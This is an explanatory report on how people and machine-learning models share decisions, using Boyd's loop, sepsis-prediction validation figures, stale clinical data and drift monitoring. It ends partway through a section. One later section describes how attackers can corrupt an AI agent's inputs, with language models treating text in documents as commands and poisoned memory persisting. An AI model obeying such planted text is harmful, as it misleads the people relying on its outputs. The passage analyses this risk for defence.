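# How people and machine-learning models share a decision cycle, and where verification fails

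## The decision cycle and what it means to verify it

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision for which a person remains responsible. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients whose condition is worsening, public bodies use them to rank cases by risk, and armed forces use them to sort intelligence. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such systems to the 1970s, when developers relied on intricate decision trees and gradually built more expert knowledge into them. Many developers now train the software on large volumes of data instead of writing its rules by hand. This training produces a model, which is a learned function that turns data about the present case into a prediction, score, text or recommendation.

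On a hospital ward, for example, a nurse measures a patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and a few other vital signs, and the readings add up to a single early warning score. The UK's Royal College of Physicians recommends a version that runs from 0 to 20. At 7 or above, staff must get an urgent review from a senior clinician, according to *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, a study of emergency admissions. The score is meant to catch clinical deterioration, an acute worsening that substantially raises a patient's short-term risk of death or serious harm. Up to 5% of hospitalised patients deteriorate in this sense, according to *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*. Machine-learning models often predict deterioration more accurately than the score does, but they still raise many false alarms.

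An alert can help a patient only if people act on it. Somebody has to notice it, compare it with the patient's condition, decide whether to call the hospital's rapid response team, and get the team there in time. The outcome then goes into the record, which developers may use to build the next model. Verifying that the system works means checking this whole sequence.

### Boyd's loop

Military and business writers often treat "decision cycle" as a synonym for the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), as Price (2024) notes in *Decision Advantage and Initiative*. The idea came from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who turned to the theory of conflict after a career in fighter tactics and aircraft design. Boyd was using the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s without writing down what the loop was. As late as 1989 he described a straight line from observing to acting,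 according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on a website about his work. He drew the full sketch in the early 1990s, while preparing his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*.

The sketch, as the Air University later issued it in a correction to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, has four main parts. Observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the results of dealing with the environment. Orientation combines five interacting elements: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and analysis and synthesis. Boyd labelled decision "hypothesis" and action "test", so acting on a decision also tests a guess about the situation. Arrows run forward from each stage to the next. Feedback runs back to observation, some of it before the decision is final. Two more arrows, marked "implicit guidance and control",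 run from orientation, one back to observation and the other directly to action.

Short versions of the loop tend to keep only the four stages and the forward arrows. The arrows they omit represent ordinary events on a hospital ward. A nurse who already suspects trouble takes readings more often and looks for different signs, so her orientation affects what she observes. She may also call for help as soon as she sees a patient's colour, without a separate decision step. And new readings keep coming in while a doctor is deciding whether to move the patient to intensive care.

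Boyd emphasised orientation most. In the notes to his sketch, he wrote that orientation shapes observation, decision and action, and that feedback shapes orientation in turn. In an earlier briefing, which Price quotes, he called orientation the "schwerpunkt", a German military term that Price translates as "centre of gravity". Two clinicians who see the same readings can form different pictures of the patient because of their training and experience, and more data may not change that.

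Many of Boyd's readers have missed this emphasis. Price cites Frans Osinga, who has long studied Boyd's thought and considers it a misconception that the loop is mainly about completing it faster than an opponent. Price finds a similar emphasis on speed and volume of information in US plans to link sensors and commanders across the armed services. But he also thinks Boyd was wrong to dismiss sensor and computer technology that later proved useful in the field. Both criticisms are relevant to learned models. A model can quickly process far more data than a ward team or an intelligence cell, but as long as a person decides, its output still has to pass through that person's orientation.

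### A loop with a learned model in it

In *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018) adapted Boyd's loop for a person and a learned model assessing the same situation. Their version has seven elements. The elements and their places in the loop come from the paper, but the ward examples below were added as illustrations.

| Element | Boyd's stage | On the ward | Who or what does the work |
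|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before the cycle starts | Past patients' records, each paired with what happened | Staff who kept the records; developers who select them |
| Input data | Observe | This patient's vital signs and laboratory results | Nurses, monitors, laboratories |
| Model | Orient | A risk score | Software |
| Judgement | Orient | The nurse's and doctor's reading of the patient | People |
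| Decision | Decide | Whether to call the response team | A person informed by the model |
| Action | Act | Examination and treatment | People, machines or both |
| Feedback data | Act | What happened to the patient afterwards | Staff who record it; developers who may retrain the model with it |

Boyd's single orientation stage has become two parallel elements, one for the model and one for the person. The model works only from the input data. The person may have those data too, perhaps in another form, and can also look at the patient directly. Preece and colleagues use "judgement" to mean a combination of knowledge, experience and wisdom, and they stress the tacit "know-how" that people find hard to put into words. The two assessments can combine into a decision in different ways. At one extreme the machine only advises, and at the other it decides while a person supervises or holds a veto.

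The authors acknowledge that where to place feedback data is a choice. Data about an action's results are observations and could sit in the observe stage, but the authors attach them to the action that produces them so that the path back to the training data is visible. For simplicity, they also leave out feedback that reaches a decision in progress and both of Boyd's guidance arrows.

The arrow from orientation back to observation is important to keep. One early warning system, CONCERN, depends on the link it represents. According to its trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the model uses patterns in nurses' documentation as a sign that they are watching a patient more closely, and predicts deterioration from that. Its input data are partly a product of human judgement, so in a system of this kind the model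 and the person are not independent assessors who each catch the other's mistakes, as a reader of the seven-element diagram might assume.

Preece and colleagues wrote for public bodies, which use the same loop for work quite unlike a ward's. They take a list of six applications from the New Orleans Office of Performance and Accountability. For finding anomalous cases, ranking work by risk or value, and early warning, they regard suitable training data as the key element. For "better, quicker decisions", they focus on how person and machine collaborate and on the delays between data, action and the use of feedback. For allocating resources and experimenting with what works, they consider the whole loop.

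### Verification and validation

Engineers evaluate software through verification and validation. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that it does what its users and the people affected need, in the conditions where it is used. Preece and colleagues describe verification colloquially as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system". Both evaluate the system, whereas a nurse who repeats a blood pressure reading after a surprising alert is checking a single output. Her check can save that patient, but it doesn't establish whether the system is any good.

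Verification is hard for learned models because their technical complexity makes the usual methods of software testing difficult to apply. Validation is hard because the software is one part of a larger process, so its effect is difficult to isolate and measure. Explanations serve the two tasks differently. In the 1980s, builders of expert systems distinguished explanations of how the software reached an answer, which help developers find faults, from explanations of why anyone should believe the answer, which help users decide whether to trust it.

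A system can pass verification and still do poorly in validation, and sepsis prediction in US hospitals is close to a textbook example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The software company Epic Systems sells a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the model's second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Their main technical measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four sites, compared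 with 0.83 to 0.86 in the company's own tests. If a hospital's specification had required an AUROC of at least 0.80, the model would have met it at every site.

What a clinician needs to know is different: given an alert, how likely is sepsis? The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends on how common the condition is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

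Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of other patients who trigger none. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to give a sensitivity of 60%. At the University of Michigan, specificity was then 83%, and 4.1% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. Out of 1,000 such patients, 41 have sepsis, and the model flags about 25 of them and misses about 16. It also flags about 163 of the 959 without sepsis, so only 13% of the flagged patients have it. This percentage, the positive predictive value, ranged from 13% to 26% across the sites. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUROC was 0.85 and sepsis was more than three times as common.

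These figures count each patient once, but staff receive repeated alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted every score and asked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the positive predictive value fell to between 2% and 4%, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about the same model, reports an AUROC of 0.86 when taking each patient's highest score before onset and 0.62 when counting every prediction. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in the same direction. If a specification doesn't say whether to count patients or predictions, the result of verification depends on which the evaluator chooses.

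The choice of patients also matters. On the developer's recommendation, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because early scores without one vary too much. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The exclusion is defensible in a technical test, but emergency departments still see these patients.

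The validation evidence for the model is mixed. Its alert burden counts against it, and Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test it locally, plan for false positives and silence repeated alerts. The evidence on timing is more favorable. When the model was right, its warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order that showed a clinician suspected sepsis. The study did not test whether the warnings improved patients' outcomes. Medical researchers use "external validation" to mean measuring accuracy on patients outside the developer's data, which is only part of validation in the engineering sense. Preece and colleagues likewise distinguish a system's outputs from its impacts. The outcomes in the CONCERN protocol are impacts: deaths in hospital, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care and readmissions.

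### Four classes of known and unknown

Preece and colleagues divide what evaluation must cover into four classes, using terms that Donald Rumsfeld made famous as US defence secretary. The classes are based on what the model can handle and what the people around it know.

Known knowns are things within the bounds of the training data that the system's creators know the model should know. For example, a patient with very low blood pressure and very fast breathing, who closely resembles hundreds in the training records, should get a high score. The authors assign these cases to verification, with retraining where the model gets them wrong. Explanations that expose the model's internal workings help developers debug it.

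Known unknowns are queries that the creators expect the model to handle, although the creators do not have the answers yet. Tomorrow's admissions are an example, because each patient is new but of a kind that the training data should make predictable. The authors call for validation of these queries. People use the predictions alongside their own judgement to decide and act, and feedback data eventually show whether the predictions were right.

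With unknown knowns, only the machine has a gap, because the person knows something outside the model's scope. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that clinicians often notice subtle signs of deterioration before these appear in early warning scores, and that common scores often detect fewer than a quarter of events in adult inpatients. A nurse may find a patient oddly quiet while every number is normal. Testing the model alone cannot show whether the ward copes with such a case. The authors therefore require the person and the model to be validated as an ensemble, through feedback data, and add that explanations may be needed to reveal what the machine is missing.

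Unknown unknowns lie outside both. Suppose a laboratory replaces an analyser, and nobody notices that the new machine reads slightly low on one blood test. The score is too reassuring, and so is the doctor's reading of the same result. Nobody can write a test for a fault they haven't thought of, so the authors direct validation at the mitigation methods instead. Here, that might mean checking whether a routine comparison between analysers would have exposed the shift, and how soon.

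The scheme is most useful for the unknown knowns, because it gives a reason to test people and the model together that no accuracy figure can supply. Its border between verification and validation is less firm. If a hospital's specification requires a certain accuracy on unseen patients, then measuring that accuracy is verification by the ordinary definition, although the scheme classes such cases as validation. The paper partly allows for this when it describes a strategy of investing in data to enlarge the known knowns and shift more of the burden to verification. A case can also change class from one model to another. A nurse's unease is an unknown known for a score built from vital signs, while CONCERN brings some traces of it into the model.

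### Automating each stage to a different degree

The seven-element loop lets a machine take part in orienting, deciding and acting, but it offers no detailed way to describe how much of each the machine does. Human-factors researchers had studied that question for longer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Each type can be automated to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the degree can differ between types within one system.

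The four types roughly match observe, orient, decide and act, though "information analysis" is much narrower than Boyd's orientation, which includes culture and experience. In the hospital, acquisition is partly automatic, since monitors record some signs and nurses measure others. Analysis is almost fully automatic when software rescores every patient every 15 minutes. Selection is partly automatic, because a threshold triggers the alert and guidance may prescribe the response. Treatment remains largely manual.

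Wood and colleagues describe a military example with a similar profile, Palantir's MetaConstellation platform, which combines satellite, radar, acoustic and shipping data with social-media posts. Its models detect objects in images and extract information from text, and Palantir claims that it can notify users automatically when the data meet conditions they have set. Acquisition and analysis are therefore heavily automated, but an officer can still decide what to do with a notification. Calling either system simply "automated" or "human-controlled" would hide which stages are automated.

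Parasuraman and colleagues argue that these levels should be chosen carefully because automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. A nurse who used to look for sick patients may spend more of her shift sorting alerts, which takes a different skill and leads to different errors. A specification that covers only the software leaves out her new task, so verification will not cover it either.

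### Where the stages blur

Both schemes are simplifications, and researchers dispute how well the account of types and levels matches behaviour at work. In a reply to a paper by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what is observed in real life. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems faced by designers of real operating environments. The four types are still a convenient way to describe what a machine does, but they are a weaker basis for predicting how people will respond to it.

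The diagrams also show a single decision-maker. Preece and colleagues concede that their loop assumes a clearly defined human role, but that large organisations often spread a decision across many people, which makes the effect of adding a model extremely hard to trace. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, give the response to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an example. Those in charge had to decide where to send police, which areas to treat as dangerous and how to run the search, based on preliminary forensic evidence and untested crowd-sourced tips. Many experts each contributed part of the decision and challenged one another.

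A ward is a smaller version of the same thing, and the category of unknown knowns may not fit when work is divided among its staff. Nurses write their concerns in the comment fields of the electronic record, but colleagues rarely view those entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. The record may therefore contain signs that a patient is in trouble that the doctor making the decision doesn't know about. A loop with a single box for judgement cannot show this difference between what staff have recorded and what the doctor knows.

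Stages can also overlap in time, which affects the data. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics before settling on a diagnosis, so the order is both an action and evidence of a partly formed decision. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor results in outside tests. Their own definition of sepsis, which follows standard clinical criteria, counts an infection as suspected when staff have taken a culture and given antibiotics, so the same treatment also helps determine which patients count as cases. Partly for this reason, they repeated the comparison, crediting the model only for warnings that came before the clinicians' first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

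## Observing: what the data show to the model and to the person

A sepsis score depends on laboratory results that go through several pieces of software before a model or a doctor uses them. One is the white blood cell count, which helps doctors recognise infection. A nurse draws the blood, an analyser counts the cells, and the laboratory's software files the number and copies it into the patient's record. Another program prepares the number for the model, and the ward's software displays it to staff. Each step can introduce a fault, and most steps have a usual check. The table gives illustrative examples.

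| Step | Fault that can enter | Usual check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing or data entry | The analyser reads low, or someone types a wrong or invented value | Calibration, range limits | A wrong value that looks plausible |
| Storage | A result goes missing, or an old one stays in place | Required fields, a limit on age | An old value with a new timestamp |
| Linkage | The count joins another patient's record | Matching name, date of birth and hospital number | A match between two people with similar details |
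| Preprocessing | Software misreads a label or unit, or fills a gap with an earlier value | Format and unit tests | A value of the right type with the wrong meaning |
| Display | The screen leaves out the time of the sample | Testing the screen with users | A correct number that the reader takes to be current |

Some of these problems come from ordinary record-keeping, not mistakes. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, point out that the date on a diabetes code is when the disease was diagnosed, not when it began. Payment rules may also influence which code a doctor bills for a visit. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies*, which followed records from clinics to data scientists and health departments, found that clinicians record patients' social circumstances inconsistently and that some data arrive late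 and incomplete.

Linkage caused problems in Agniel and colleagues' own data because the two hospitals they studied identified deaths mainly by matching patients' details to a federal list. A missing or incorrect detail could leave a dead patient recorded as alive. Wrong labels can cause similar problems in radiology. *State of the AI*, an account of monitoring algorithms that a radiology group built for its own use, describes a router that reads each image file's header to choose which algorithms to run. If the header is wrong, the right algorithm may never run, leaving staff with no output to check.

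### Why an old record passes the checks

Suppose a patient's white cell count was 7.2 thousand per microlitre at 6 a.m. yesterday, within the normal range of roughly 4 to 10. The patient developed a fever overnight, and a new count would be 16, but nobody has taken one. A format check confirms that the stored entry is a number with the right unit, and a range check confirms that the count is possible in a human. The entry still passes both checks this morning because neither compares it with the patient's present condition.

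To catch out-of-date data, the software needs a limit on age, and it must measure age from the right time. A result can have one timestamp for when the nurse drew the blood, another for when the laboratory filed the result, and a third for when an interface copied it to the model's database. If the database keeps only the third, a day-old result that arrived an hour ago appears to be an hour old. This is one reason to record provenance, meaning where data came from and how they changed on the way. The limit must also suit the measurement, since a heart rate can go out of date in minutes but a blood group normally stays the same for life.

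A strict limit turns old values into missing ones, which software often handles by forward filling, or repeating the last known value until a new one arrives. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used forward filling in a model that predicts death in hospital, then filled any remaining gaps with later values, a method called backward filling. Unless developers add the age of each value as a separate input, the model cannot distinguish a repeated value from a fresh one.

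In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) found a fault linked to ageing data in a deployed system. Over about three months and 212 admissions, they logged the use of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. As the time since the last laboratory measurement rose from under 2 hours to over 22, the predicted risk fell, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The researchers call this failure invisible at the bedside. A clinician looking at one low score has no reason to suspect it, and it became apparent only from the accumulated logs.

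Military intelligence records of places can also become outdated. A building's coordinates can remain correct to the metre after its use has changed. An outdated record played a part in the strike on Minab in Iran.

### What the timing of a test reveals

Doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about, so a hospital record reflects the staff's behaviour as well as the patient's body. Agniel and colleagues measured how much information this behaviour carries. They examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year (2005–06). For each test, they picked one result per patient at random and predicted whether the record would show the patient alive three years later.

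All the models included age, sex and race. Some added the test result and any flag marking it as high or low. Others added only the circumstances of the order: the hour, the day of the week, and whether and how recently the patient had had the same test before. Whether a test was ordered at all was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 174 tests, the result, the circumstances or both improved the prediction, and in 118 of these (68%) the circumstances predicted survival better than the result did.

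Among patients with a normal white cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with a high count at that hour. The proposed explanation is that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The clinical setting, such as whether the patient was in hospital or visiting a clinic, explained only part of the difference.

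The study used deliberately simple models that compared two kinds of information, one type of test at a time, so it can't show how heavily a present-day risk score depends on timing. But its central observation fits other evidence. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale of physical status, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1.

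A missing test is therefore informative, and its meaning depends on local habits. This may explain BEACON's behaviour. If doctors in the training data retested the patients they worried about, a long gap between tests would have been a sign of stability, and the model would have learned to lower its score after one. Neither study proves that this happened in Bern.

Subasri and colleagues tested the effect of changing habits more directly, by simulating deployment with past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the number of tests for BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots) changed, and their monitoring detected a shift in the data both times. The model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.11 for patients with tumours after the D-dimer change. At two other hospitals,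 the laboratory switched to a more sensitive troponin test, and the monitoring detected no shift. In this study, changes in how often staff used a test did more harm than replacing a test.

### What the person can see that the model cannot

A nurse at the bedside can see things that never reach the model, but a doctor covering several wards from an office may have only the record. Similarly, in public administration, a caseworker who interviews an applicant can observe more than one who only reads the completed form. Preece and colleagues note that a decision-maker may also deal with the system only through an operator, which puts one more person between the decision and the situation.

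The difference matters because people often count human review as a second check. Suppose that 20 records in every 1,000 are wrong in a way that misleads the model. If a nurse examines every patient and notices nine out of ten of these errors, 2 remain. If a doctor reads the same records on a screen, and nothing else on the screen contradicts them, all 20 remain, even if the doctor is more skilled than the nurse and reasons well from what is there. Adding a third reviewer with the same screen would not help. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks.

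How independently a person can check a model also depends on the fault. BEACON's users in Bern noticed for themselves that alarms often sounded just after patients arrived. The logs showed the same pattern, with 16.5% of all alarms coming in the first hour after admission, at about the same rate in patients who later went into circulatory or respiratory failure as in those who remained stable. The unit stopped sending these early alerts to doctors, who were already paying close attention to new patients. Staff could recognise the unhelpful alarms because they were standing next to the patients, but they had no comparable way to see when scores were too low because the laboratory data were old.

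An independent check therefore needs a source that the fault has not affected. On a hospital ward, that could be an examination or a fresh blood sample, and in intelligence work it could be a recent image from a different sensor. A second database is independent only if it did not copy its entry from the first.

### Faults that surface late

Checks at each step work best when faults appear quickly, but many faults take time to appear. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build models for uses such as healthcare, farming, credit and road safety. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The paper defines a "data cascade" as a chain of events in which a problem with data causes growing harm later. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced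 at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

The most common kind of cascade, which 54.7% reported, began when a model trained on tidy data was used in the physical world. Wind or rain moved a traffic camera slightly, and the software stopped detecting violations. Small specks of dust on images caused models that detected eye disease to fail. One interviewee said a drop of oil or water could blur an image enough for a model to wrongly detect cancer. These cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment.

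The delay arose partly because teams often had no measure of data quality and relied on the accuracy of the whole system, which can remain acceptable when a fault affects only some cases. The interviews are good evidence of how such faults develop, but the 92% is not a failure rate for deployed models, because the researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts and referrals, and the figures come from what those participants chose to recount.

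Later interviews suggest that the problem persists. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, many of them in the car industry. One engineer said that an automated sanity check cannot detect a misplaced lane marking in laser-scan data, and that people cannot inspect every marking. Others described defects that crossed several stages, each of which looked correct to the team responsible for it. Teams owned individual sources, models or checks, but nobody owned the chain connecting them. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study of hospitals, describes a similar gap. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists the entanglement of data, model and infrastructure among the obstacles to locating the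 cause of a fault.

### Monitoring the inputs

Organisations can look for some of these faults by monitoring the input data as a whole for distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. Monitoring inputs is fast because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. A hospital, for example, can compare this week's blood tests with last year's before it knows which patients recovered.

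One widely used measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D. It is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = maximum over all x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

F_ref(x) is the share of reference results at or below x, and F_new(x) is the same share among recent results. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 white cell counts from the period when it tested its model. The laboratory then installs an analyser that reads slightly low, and the hospital collects 200 new counts.

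| Count at or below (thousand per microlitre) | Reference share | New share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

A program would compare the shares at every observed value, but if these five include the largest gap, D is 0.14. For samples of n and m independent results, D would exceed about 1.36 × √((n + m) ÷ (n × m)) by chance about 5% of the time. Here the limit is 0.105, so the monitor raises an alert. With 50 new counts the limit would be 0.197, and the same faulty analyser would go unnoticed for longer. With 20,000 counts in each sample the limit would be 0.014, and a difference too small to affect any patient could trigger an alert.

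Monitoring more inputs produces more false alerts. The Toronto model had 91 inputs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce four or five alerts per round on average even if nothing had changed. Subasri and colleagues instead fed the data through a trained classifier and compared the distribution of its outputs, the method that had performed best in their tests with artificial shifts. They also compared data in 14-day windows. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the comparison over the whole period showed no shift, but the windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

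Such comparisons cannot detect some faults. If a linkage error swaps the white cell counts of two patients, the set of counts stays the same and D does not change. One outdated record among thousands barely changes D. The monitor treats a fault already present in the reference data as normal. The relationship between inputs and outcomes can also change while the inputs keep the same distribution, for example when a new treatment makes a dangerous condition survivable.

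An alert also does not establish that the model has got worse. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that a large shift in inputs can be harmless or harmful, depending on where it falls relative to the model's decision boundary. It also cites work showing that if engineers mistake a change in the inputs for a change in how common the disease is, their corrections can make the model's probabilities less accurate.

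Simple operational measures may give a more useful warning. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four deployed clinical systems within one large healthcare organisation, whose developers did not retrain or adjust them during the study. Worsening performance was more strongly associated with changes in which data were available, and when, than with changes in the patient population. Missing inputs and late data gave early signs of trouble, while monitoring based on outcomes had to wait for staff to document them. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often the event occurs, often worsened before the model's ability to rank patients did. Four systems at one organisation can't establish how common this is, and the associations don't prove that late data caused the decline. Still, missing and late data take little effort to measure, and measuring them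 can help detect stale records that pass format and range checks.

Many hospitals do not monitor to this standard. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored after implementation in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection. Researchers have proposed several drift monitors for medical imaging, but *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* refers to only a few recent reports of monitoring in use.

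### When someone corrupts the data on purpose

A forger can study the checks and make false data resemble good data, which accidental faults would do only by chance. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Schneier and Raghavan (2025) argue that this undermines the observe stage of many newer systems. They focus on AI agents, which are models that use software tools in a repeated loop, often while reading material from the internet. They say traditional accounts of Boyd's loop assumed that the decision-maker could trust the inputs. An agent that searches the web takes in material that an opponent may have written, and the observe stage cannot authenticate that material or confirm that nobody has improperly altered it.

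They also argue that because a model must work from a compressed representation of the world, such as text or image data, an attacker can change the representation without changing the world. In their words, attackers "can attack the map" instead of the territory. A model that interprets false input accurately will still produce a false output, so reducing the model's own errors doesn't solve the problem. Language models add another difficulty because they process instructions and source material in the same form and may treat text in a document as a command. Faster loops worsen these problems by leaving less time for verification.

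Corruption can also outlast its source. Schneier and Raghavan warn that systems that retain conversation history carry earlier compromises forward. Gopinath and colleagues heard of a coding agent that behaved strangely until its users cleared its corrupted memory, though only three of their participants discussed agents' memory in any depth. The memory in such a system is also input data, so checking only the original documents would miss a fault in the memory.

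The essay is an argument from how these systems work and reports no experiment or attack rate. It also overstates the contrast with the past. The authors say physics constrained what a fighter pilot's radar could show, but they acknowledge that stealth and jamming have been among the most successful ways of fooling it. Their case is strongest for systems that depend on open sources, such as an intelligence platform that takes in social-media posts. It is weaker for a ward model whose inputs come from the hospital's own monitors and laboratory, because an attacker would first need access to those systems or to someone who enters the data.

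Digital signatures and audit logs help with part of the problem. A signature can show that a record has not changed since a known laboratory or sensor issued it, but not that the record was true then or is still true now. Schneier and Raghavan call for ways to verify the interpretation and context of data as well as the data themselves, but they offer no method and doubt that present designs allow one. The user's practical defence is still to compare the data with a separate source, though an opponent who knows which source that is may try to corrupt it too.

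## Orienting: how the model forms its assessment and what its tests show

A risk score can be wrong even when every input is right, because it also depends on the rule that turns the inputs into a number. Developers derive a learned model's rule from past cases, so a reviewer can't compare it line by line with a written requirement. Reviewers rely mainly on test results, but a model that tests well can still perform badly in use.

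### From past cases to a score

Epic's sepsis models come from supervised learning. Developers give the training software past cases, each with a label that records the answer the model should give. For a sepsis model, a case might be one hospital stay, labelled "sepsis" or "no sepsis". The first version of Epic's model was a logistic regression, which has a simple form:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

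Each x is an input, such as heart rate, and each b is a weight. The training software starts with provisional weights, calculates a risk for every past patient and compares it with the label. A loss function turns each mismatch into a number, which is large when a patient with sepsis received a low risk. The software repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss until it stops falling. Epic used a penalised form, in which large weights add to the loss, which makes the model less likely to fit peculiarities of the patients in the training data.

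The second version uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can fit it to their own records before using it. Such a model is harder to inspect than a list of weights, and image-processing models are usually harder still. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), they may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers corresponding to the weights above. Few of these parameters have a plain meaning in terms of the problem.

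A flexible model can memorise its training cases, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Developers therefore hold back some labelled cases, often chosen at random, and measure accuracy on those. If the held-out cases include 200 patients with sepsis and the model flags 160 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. A larger test set from the same source would narrow that margin, but sensitivity could still differ at another hospital, where the patients may be different.

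### What a held-out test verifies

Ordinary software is easier to test than a machine-learning model because the tester can work out the right answer. The specification for a dose calculator might be 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 400 milligrams. A tester can try a patient just under 80 kilograms and another just over, and trace a wrong answer to a line of code. No such rule gives the correct sepsis score for a particular patient, so developers can only test a sepsis model against past patients and their labels.

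Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, trace the difficulty of verification to the specification. A conventional specification defines either the output for each input or how to calculate it. For a learned model, the choice of data set and training objective implies the specification. They ask what anyone can verify a system against when nobody has stated explicitly what it should do.

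A hospital can still require a certain accuracy on held-out data and check whether the model achieves it, but that accuracy is an average over all the test patients. If 3% of them are pregnant, a model could misjudge every pregnant patient and still be right about 97% of patients. The Department of Defense guidebook says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many learned components. Its reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input and a complex dependence on the training data. Developers also change these systems quickly, so a test result may describe a version no longer in use.

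Kroll and Berzins consider setting bounds on what the model may do a partial remedy. For example, a hospital might require that a lower blood pressure never reduces the sepsis score when other inputs stay the same. In a simple logistic regression, a reviewer could confirm this from the sign of one weight. A more complex model might need formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about every input within a stated range. The guidebook recommends these alongside physical testing. A proof can cover cases that no test set contains, but only for the properties that someone wrote down. Kroll and Berzins also warn that its assumptions are hard to validate.

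They also claim that performance in real scenarios is "necessarily lower" than estimates from laboratory tests, which is too strong. The second version of Epic's model had a higher AUROC at two of the four health systems in the 2026 evaluation than in any of the company's own tests, although each system had first fitted the model to its own patients. Their underlying point, that a finite data set can't cover everything that may happen in a physical environment, is sounder. It is a reason to expect surprises, usually bad ones, but not a fixed loss of accuracy.

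### The same model where the condition is rarer

Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, so it can change greatly when a model is used somewhere new, even if the model stays the same. Suppose two wards each use a model for 1,000 patients, and in both wards it flags 80% of patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of those who don't unflagged (its specificity).

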